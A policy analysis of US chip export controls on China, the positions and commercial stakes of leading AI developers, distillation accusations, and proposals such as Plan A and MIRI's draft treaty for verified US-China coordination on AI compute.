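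The comparison with uranium depends on how closely capability follows compute. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of chips. It also concerns training, and a terrorist group would not need to train a frontier model if it could download one. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want companies to guard model weights and stop dangerous use. Controls on chips are more useful against a small state that wants to train its own models or run millions of copies.

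The Chip Security Act is well suited to keeping chips from rogue actors, because tracking helps to find stolen or resold chips wherever they go. The AI Overwatch Act does less for this goal, since a large Chinese technology company is a competitor and not a terrorist group. A developer that cares mostly about rogue actors could support strict tracking and remain undecided about a ban on sales to China. Belfield goes further and would let countries import advanced chips only if they met international safety rules, which would give them a reason to join an agreement.

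### What evidence should change a developer's mind

The gap between American and Chinese models is the most direct test of the controls. If the US kept a tenfold advantage in compute for another two years and Chinese models still caught up, compute would matter much less than supporters think. Belfield names several developments that could cause this, including large improvements in algorithms and in distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. If the gap widened after an effective ban on rented chips, that would be evidence for the controls, provided US developers had not become more secretive at the same time.

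Export controls on chips could also matter less if Chinese factories make more of their own. Suppose China's compute grew sixfold a year, mostly from domestic chips, while America's grew fourfold. A tenfold American advantage would shrink to fourfold in a little over two years, regardless of what Nvidia was allowed to sell. A developer would then have less reason to put political effort into chip sales and more reason to put it into controls on chipmaking machines, security or an agreement.

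Better figures on smuggling could strengthen or weaken the case for export controls. If tracking showed that most of China's advanced compute was smuggled or rented, the present controls would look weak, but stricter enforcement could achieve more. If little was, the eight-month gap would be roughly the most the controls can achieve, and a developer could judge whether that justified the drawbacks.

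Supporters of export controls who care about safety should worry most that American companies will keep using their lead to build faster. Binding limits on all US developers, or even one company giving up several months of its own lead, would address this concern better than another estimate of Chinese chip production.

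## Where does each developer stand on chip export controls?

Anthropic is the only leading American developer that has consistently asked for stricter chip export controls since 2025. OpenAI also called for strict controls in 2025. It had stopped pressing for them by October 2026 but reportedly resumed in November. Google and Microsoft have supported some controls and opposed others. Meta and xAI have said little in public. Several Chinese developers have admitted that they are short of chips.

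All these companies have money at stake in export controls, so what a company has given up for its position is better evidence of where it stands than what it has said.

### Anthropic has asked for more each time

In April 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the Biden-era AI diffusion rule and tighten it. It wanted a lower limit on how many chips buyers in most countries could get without a licence, and more money for enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". The administration dropped the rule, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later acknowledged that smuggling was a real problem.

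Chinese companies were getting access to Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is majority-owned by firms based in China or another restricted country. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that much revenue suggests that Anthropic believes in the policy, although the ban also protected its product, which some of those customers might have been copying.

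Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. His statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), calls access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips and urged it to refuse the H200 as well. He argued that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization.

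Chhabra thought chipmaking machines gave even more lasting leverage than chips, because China can stockpile or smuggle chips but would find it very hard to build a full set of machines itself. He wanted allied governments to match American restrictions and to stop their companies from servicing machines in Chinese factories. The MATCH Act later included both ideas.

He also suggested that the government consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's own models went well beyond this proposal, but it showed how bluntly officials might use such a power.

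At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei criticized Trump's decision to approve H200 chip sales to China, comparing the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the US tightens its controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the US leaves the loopholes open and Chinese developers nearly catch up. Anthropic asks for tougher action on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, penalties for distillation, and more exports of American AI.

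On safety, the paper argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. To show that China depends on foreign chips, it cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is harder to accept. The paper cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China. By the earlier formulas, that would give the US a lead of about 21 months if only compute mattered, but about eight months if both countries shared new methods. Anthropic replies that more compute lets developers run more experiments and so discover better methods, but this extends the lead only if they keep the methods secret.

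Anthropic broke most clearly with other companies in September 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act from the defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills and quit the group, according to Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. ITI argued that the bills would weaken America's position in world markets, and called the 18-month period in the AI Overwatch Act "an eternity".

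In December, Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Over 20 months, Anthropic had expanded its demands from chips to chipmaking equipment, rented computing power and models, without withdrawing any.

### OpenAI changed course twice

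OpenAI started with a similar position. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). That October it asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. These positions are compatible, because a company can want China to have fewer chips and also want fewer obstacles to testing its models.

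By June 2026, OpenAI was saying much less about chips. Its proposed federal framework for AI had one line on the subject, a call to "strengthen export controls", and did not name China. Politico, citing congressional aides and lobbyists who knew OpenAI's position, reported on 20 October that the company had stopped pushing for strict limits. One aide complained that OpenAI's officials "were with us on this" but had since become harder to read.

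Supporters of the three chip bills had counted on OpenAI to help get them through Congress after the midterm elections. OpenAI had not publicly opposed the bills, but it was still paying dues to ITI, a trade group that had. ITI told Curi that its members were "aligned" against them. That is weak evidence of OpenAI's own position, since trade groups often overstate their members' agreement, but OpenAI did not leave ITI as Anthropic did.

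The change seems to have puzzled people inside OpenAI too. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, posted a news story about the company's changing stance in its Slack and asked what its policy on chip exports was. If a senior researcher didn't know the policy, congressional aides and foreign officials probably didn't either.

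OpenAI's silence did not last. On 13 November, less than four weeks after Politico's story, Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. OpenAI's position in late 2026 is therefore closer to Anthropic's than it was in October, though it has put much less effort into the issue.

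### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google told the White House in March 2025 that it supported balanced export controls but that the diffusion rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. Google is one of those companies and rents out computing power around the world, so it would have lost customers under limits on chips in friendly countries. It also belongs to ITI and has not publicly disagreed with the group over the three bills.

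Microsoft objected to the diffusion rule for a similar reason. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the caps on chips would hold back American companies in friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. He wanted the caps removed but accepted the rule's security standards. That November, Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chip sellers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress did not adopt it. Both positions suited Microsoft's business, since it buys large numbers of chips and rents them out abroad.

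Microsoft may also benefit from Chinese customers. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) describes a report that Microsoft could let ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The talks may not lead to a deal, but a deal would give ByteDance the kind of access that Anthropic ended for Chinese-owned companies in 2025, and would let it use a leading American model without buying chips.

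Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on the three bills. Both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has invested in xAI. Meta also earns about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers based in China, who could suffer if Beijing retaliated against American companies. These are reasons to stay quiet, but they do not show what either company has told Congress in private.

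The three bills may also divide companies in different ways. A July 2026 article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), a Republican supporter of the bills, found significant opposition in the tech industry to all three, but different lobbying on each. A company that rents out chips might oppose tracking rules and be indifferent to limits on chipmaking machines. A company's general statement of support for "export controls" is therefore weak evidence of how it will lobby on a particular bill.

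### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese developers have been fairly open about their lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

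Anthropic's paper cites similar remarks by an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said the effect of supplying China with restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. If the executive is right, this counts against Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology.

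Talking about the shortage gives these executives an excuse for being behind, and it may help persuade their government to subsidise chips or approve imports. Anthropic also chose the examples in its paper to support its case. But according to the paper, the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media. An executive who admits that the controls hurt is contradicting them, which makes the admission more credible.

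### Distillation became part of the case for chip controls

Supporters of chip controls have to explain why Chinese models are only months behind if China has a tenth of the compute. Sceptics conclude that chips matter less than supporters think. Anthropic answers that Chinese developers close the gap by using smuggled or rented chips and by distilling American models.

OpenAI was the first to make the accusation, saying in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek gave a partial reply that September in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It denied training its R1 model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but said the underlying model had learned from web pages that may have included text written by other companies' AI.

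In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. Anthropic made its accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month, citing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies do not appear to have answered Anthropic publicly.

The accusations soon appeared in lobbying for the chip bills. In June, a coalition wrote to Congress about the chip measures in the defence bill. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) also asked for sanctions that would make distillation attempts "cost more than they yield". By then a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and the White House science office had published a memo on the practice.

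Chhabra made the largest claims in July. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that virtually all of China's leading developers were distilling American models. He said Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped them. He estimated the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation.

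The jump from 24,000 accounts to millions each week is hard to interpret. The practice may have grown enormously, or Chhabra may have been counting more loosely, perhaps by including every account a reseller opened. Anthropic also has an interest in a high number, and outsiders cannot check the figure without the company's records. The basic accusation is still plausible, and Anthropic's paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut for Chinese developers.

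Chhabra's estimate also raises a problem for his own argument about chips. If distillation shortens the US lead by six to nine months, stopping it would double the current lead. Under the earlier formula, in which both sides learn new methods at once, the US would need about a hundredfold compute advantage, instead of a tenfold one, to gain that much time. That makes it hard to see why chips should be the most important factor the government can control. A partial answer in Anthropic's paper is that distillation itself takes compute, so fewer chips would also make it harder.

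The distillation argument can also make the case for chip controls hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame cheating if they keep up. But Anthropic's explanation can be tested. If Anthropic closes most of the accounts and other American companies do the same, the gap should start to widen. If it stays at about eight months, distillation probably mattered less than Chhabra thinks.

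American developers are taking their own steps as well as looking to Congress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their limits on using their models' answers to train other models. In its paper, Anthropic also asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

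### Is Anthropic protecting its market?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's position on export controls is self-interested. Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei angrily denied having said. A few months later, David Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Both critics had an interest too, since Huang sells the chips and Sacks was advising a president who had decided to let Huang sell more of them.

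Anthropic's own documents provide better evidence for the critics. In the 2028 paper's good scenario, Chinese AI companies cannot compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. That would be very profitable for a company whose expensive models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Chhabra told the Senate that voluntary standards for trusted AI would naturally lead allied countries to prefer American models. If Congress applied Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers to the whole industry, Anthropic's competitors would lose sales that Anthropic had already given up.

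The 2028 paper also does not say how much of a 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic would use for safety, so critics can reasonably ask why the public should help the company get further ahead.

Still, commercial interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic has done. The company gave up revenue from Chinese-owned customers and publicly attacked Trump's decision on the H200. After the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company kept supporting bills that would give the department more to enforce. A company that cared only about its market could have left the lobbying to others and received the same protection. Anthropic probably believes its argument and also profits from it. The profit is a reason to check Anthropic's figures against estimates from people who do not compete with Chinese developers, though it does not make the argument wrong.

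### Why do American developers disagree?

American developers differ more in what they could lose by speaking up for export controls than in what they could gain from less Chinese competition. All of them would benefit from protection against that competition, so that benefit cannot explain their disagreement. OpenAI, Google and Meta all face cheap Chinese models, yet none has lobbied for the controls as hard as Anthropic.

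OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia may explain its position on export controls, since it gives the company good reason not to campaign against Nvidia's sales. CSET's *Worth Knowing* describes a 2025 deal, worth up to $100 billion, that would make Nvidia an investor in OpenAI and guarantee OpenAI a supply of chips, with priority access to the best ones. According to Stan, Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier at an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase.

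Smaller customers may worry about their place in the queue for chips. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* mentions a fear that Huang would retaliate against critics when allocating chips, though he said on a podcast that he doesn't do this. The newsletter still calls it surprising that so few AI companies had publicly supported the limits Congress was considering.

Anthropic, however, has supported export controls despite Nvidia's promise in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two weeks after that promise, Anthropic's Chhabra asked the Senate to block sales of the H200. Anthropic could more safely annoy Nvidia because it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. But Google depends on Nvidia less than almost anyone, and it has not backed the bills either. Its worldwide cloud business is a more likely reason for that than dependence on Nvidia.

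OpenAI also needs the administration's goodwill. By October 2025 it had explored data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Argentina and Norway, and was relying on its partner Oracle to help with chip export rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). Around the same time, it asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chipmaking to AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). One lobbyist told Politico that OpenAI had "got the message" and that nobody wanted to challenge the president.

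The timing of OpenAI's return supports this explanation. In late October 2026, White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on the proposed chip controls, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. News that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress came about two weeks later. Backing the measures was less risky once the White House was helping to shape them. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI had not changed in those weeks, so dependence on Nvidia does not by itself explain why OpenAI first went quiet and then spoke up.

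Other things had changed, though. Politico's story had embarrassed OpenAI, the company's staff were asking questions, and a smuggling scandal had weakened Nvidia in Washington. The White House had also given technical advice on the three bills before September, so supporting them was never open defiance of the administration. Fear of the administration is the most likely single explanation for OpenAI's silence, but the evidence comes mainly from anonymous lobbyists and the suggestive timing of events.

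Anthropic had less goodwill to protect. The Pentagon had blacklisted it early in 2026, before the June order, and staying quiet about chips would probably not have repaired the relationship. But Anthropic had taken the same position in 2025, when it had more to lose, which is the strongest evidence that it acts partly from conviction. Officials could reasonably expect Anthropic to keep supporting controls under the next administration, and OpenAI's support to depend more on what that administration wants.

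| Developer | Position in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed the diffusion rule; opposed H200 sales; barred Chinese-owned customers | Supports all three chip bills; left ITI over them | Competes with cheaper Chinese models; has Nvidia as an investor but also uses Google's and Amazon's chips |
| OpenAI | Backed "strict export controls" on China | Quiet in October; reportedly behind the effort in Congress by November | Depends heavily on Nvidia for chips and money; has explored data centres abroad |
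| Google | Supported balanced controls; criticised the diffusion rule | No public break with ITI, which opposes the three bills | Designs its own chips; rents out computing power worldwide |
| Microsoft | Opposed caps on friendly countries; backed priority for American chip buyers | Unclear on the three bills | Buys many chips; reportedly discussed selling ByteDance access to OpenAI's models |
| Meta | Little said in public | No known position on the three bills | Buys Nvidia chips; earns about a tenth of its revenue from Chinese advertisers |
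| xAI | Little said in public | No known position on the three bills | Buys Nvidia chips; has Nvidia as an investor |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek had named the chip ban as its main problem in 2024 | Executives still describe a shortage of compute | Would gain from buying or renting more American chips |

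## What would coordination with China involve, and what can a company do towards it?

An agreement with China on AI could be as small as an emergency contact line or as large as a treaty that lets each country inspect the other's data centres. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a contact line. The treaties exist only as researchers' drafts, but these drafts are still useful to a developer because they show which checks the two sides would need, most of which nobody has built yet.

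### Plan A: count the chips, then raise the ceiling together

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government acts wisely, but that China cheats whenever it would benefit from doing so.

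*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, argues that China might sign because its leaders worry about disruption and loss of control much as American ones do, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A commenter on the scenario objected that Xi Jinping and the people around him would make the decision, and that a deal which made ordinary citizens much richer might weaken their hold on power. The criticism is fair because the scenario distinguishes between the interests of the US president, Congress and the companies but treats Beijing as a single actor. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, offers a partial answer, which is that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist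 Party's rule too.

Plan A requires the two governments to know where the AI chips are, but not to trust each other. They first take joint control of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the governments could order all these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and could send inspectors to check. Next, the governments count the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help to trace the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other's auditors may enter. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

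According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world stops training new models while the two countries negotiate, though people can keep using existing ones. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and the plan is for AIs at that level to spend about ten years working out how to make smarter ones safe.

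To decide what to allow under the ceiling, regulators need to know what researchers are doing. Plan A therefore includes "total research transparency", under which companies publish their training code and algorithms and keep only the model weights and some data secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee who had just run an assessment of several AI companies, describes how outside assessment works now. METR had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group of its staff could discuss the answers, because the companies had not yet decided what to redact. The employee concedes that full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead, and expects that the world will have to settle for outside audits.

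### A draft treaty that stops instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, under which the US and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Otherwise, the next most advanced developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

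The treaty bans training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A developer needs approval and must accept monitoring to use between 10^22 and 10^24, and faces no restrictions below that. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would rule out training even another model with that much computation. Existing models would stay in use.

Under the treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They reach 10^22 in a week, however, so someone could still use a small unmonitored cluster for training that requires approval.

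Governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough for states to interview them and track where they work. Auditors from the US and China could sit inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

The treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council that includes the US and China must approve each one unanimously, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whatever it concluded from the veto.

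| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Stops briefly, then resumes under a rising ceiling | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| AI chips | Grow in number, in data centres that both sides audit | Stay in use, but under monitoring |
| Research on more capable AI | Public, with limits on dangerous methods | Banned |
| Length | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
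| If a country leaves | Each side destroys its most exposed data centres | It gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its large chip clusters |

The two groups disagree about what a pause is for. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that much of a long pause at a low level of capability could be wasted, because what researchers learn about the safety of today's models may not carry over to later kinds. The co-author would use more capable AIs, with safeguards, to do the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could trust such AIs with the job and regard using them as an irresponsible gamble, and if they are right, Plan A's pause comes too late.

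### Hidden chips, better algorithms and a broken deal

A country could try to keep some chips out of the count. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that, with a year's head start, a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the US getting clear evidence, with a median estimate of about 0.5%. In one version of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, while the open projects use about 100 million for research. That is 200 times as many, so the secret project would not keep up by running more experiments.

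It also could not make up the difference with ordinary devices. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and home computers.

Better algorithms are the greater danger, because they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a secret project with 1/200 of the open projects' compute could, in just under five years, match the models the open projects had at the start. At the tenfold rate that IFP thinks possible, it would need 2.3 years. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That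 forecast therefore depends on the two governments slowing algorithmic research as well as counting chips.

Publishing all research also helps whoever is cheating. One Plan A co-author estimates that about 38% of progress would leak to secret projects in usable form under total transparency, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. In return, the outside world would get 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of none. Plan A tries to limit the damage by getting most of its progress from more chips, which inspectors can guard. It also removes much of the reward for inventing new algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately.

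MIRI's ban on research addresses the same danger more directly but is much harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of normal progress. One discovery of that size could make either treaty's limits outdated.

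MIRI's treaty may also have come too late in its present form. MIRI wanted to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, it wrote, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which means more intrusive inspections. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that AI already does a large part of the work of AI research.

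The deal could fail even if nobody cheats. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years at about 50%, while the co-author quoted above puts the risk from a covert project at about 20%. *Introducing Plan A* cites nuclear treaties as a warning. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

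If the Plan A deal broke down, the world could be worse off than before it, because the two countries would have spent years adding chips. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because companies could use them all in a race once the rules were gone. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its chips so close to the other, so each would destroy them when the deal ended. A US government that has just tightened its chip rules seems very unlikely to ship millions of chips to China's border, and Mongolia and Canada might also object. A cap on the number of chips would be simpler, and *Additional research for Plan A* suggests exploring one.

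Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that *AI 2040* tests its policy in a world where the necessary political change has already happened. Its authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and no company should plan on the assumption that it will. But a smaller agreement would need many of the same tools, so a company's work on them could still be useful without Plan A.

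### Smaller steps

IFP wants the US and China to use their existing talks to write similar guidelines on automated AI research, with thresholds for dangerous activity. A developer that crossed a threshold would move chips and people into safety research, defences or serving customers, so AI would keep spreading through the economy while the riskiest work slowed. The two governments would also discuss which verification tools each could accept. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments that cannot verify subtler limits may have to shut down data centres.

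The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September talks. It wanted an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems, a definition of the threats that would justify slowing down, and a regular working group that could include companies. It also wanted both countries to declare that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public, and it wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement about the risk of losing control.

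Agreeing on what counts as a security threat would probably be the hardest part. In a post before the talks, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. Center for American Progress staff saw this as an opening and adopted the phrase. But Washington defends its chip controls as a security measure and Beijing calls them an attempt to hold China back, so the two could agree on the phrase and still disagree about nearly every case. The broadcaster also said in the post that the US should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models, and singled out Anthropic.

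Hidden chips are less of a threat to these proposals, which set no limit that a secret data centre could break. But the proposals are easy to ignore, because IFP does not ask anyone to commit to its guidelines, and a country could attend every meeting of a working group without slowing down.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The US and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But expectations for 2026 were low. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said that the US could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

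The talks took place later that month. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public at the time. The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council did so a day later. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

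The announcement therefore partly met two of the Center for American Progress's five proposals, the red phone and the regular meetings. It did not define a security threat or commit anyone to publishing research. It also did not define what counts as an incident, which matters a great deal because the channel is for reporting incidents.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) highlighted how differently the two presidents spoke about AI rules.

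Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so generals on either side have little to rely on.

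MIRI's researchers sketched six stages by which two countries that distrust each other might work up to the treaty they propose, which help show how far the 2026 talks have got. The first stage starts with a joint declaration by the heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals or banks with AI. The second includes secure contact lines, confidential yearly reports on each country's most important systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China have agreed on a contact line, which belongs to the second stage, but have not published the declaration from the first.

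### Tools and trial inspections

Only governments can send inspectors into foreign chip factories, search for hidden data centres, impose sanctions or outlaw a type of research. But AI companies have engineers, chips and large data centres doing real work, which the people developing verification mostly lack.

One promising tool is the network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the much faster links between the chips inside would be harder to install. Network taps would fit into existing buildings, so a developer could try them without waiting for new chips.

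*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, describes how inspectors could use such taps. The equipment records the traffic and commits the operator to that record, so that nobody can later replace it with a more innocent one. Inspectors then examine the evidence in a room with no outside connection, and rerun some of the work on separate machines to see whether the results match. Small, simple devices compare the results because they are easier to check for tampering. The design doesn't require a chip that both countries trust, which is a considerable advantage when one country designs most of the chips.

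Researchers need AI servers to test this properly. IFP says that one server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. A frontier developer could lend a cluster of that size with little effect on its own research.

IFP also proposes a contest in which companies or national AI institutes try to cheat each other. Each team gets a small cluster, signs a mock agreement, for instance to run models but not train them, and wins prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or proving that another team did. The contest would expose weaknesses that a tool's inventors had missed, although IFP admits that it could not match the efforts of a real intelligence service. Chinese participants would make the results more convincing in Beijing. IFP accepts that American government involvement could make other countries trust the tools less, but thinks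 speed matters more.

The next step is to let inspectors into a working data centre. They can often use power meters, for example, to tell training from ordinary use, because training draws more power, in large coordinated peaks. Nobody knows whether the method still works when the operator tries to disguise one as the other. A developer could test this at one of its own sites by running both kinds of work while outsiders try to tell them apart. It could start with inspectors from METR or an allied institute, and invite Chinese observers once it knows the equipment does not expose customers' data or model weights.

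Companies have already accepted some scrutiny of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in METR's assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, and METR has run a first exercise in testing defences from the inside, which took one employee three weeks. Both gave the companies practice in letting outsiders examine them, though neither was an inspection under an agreement.

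### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest checking for four dangers before sharing work with a rival. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal national secrets, or create an opportunity for harm, such as hiding a back door in shared software. They compared four research areas and found verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures) particularly suitable for cooperation.

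Some other safety work is riskier to share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes models better behaved but also more useful, so a company that taught the method to a rival would improve the rival's product. Tests for knowledge of biological weapons are risky to share because they can contain sensitive information themselves.

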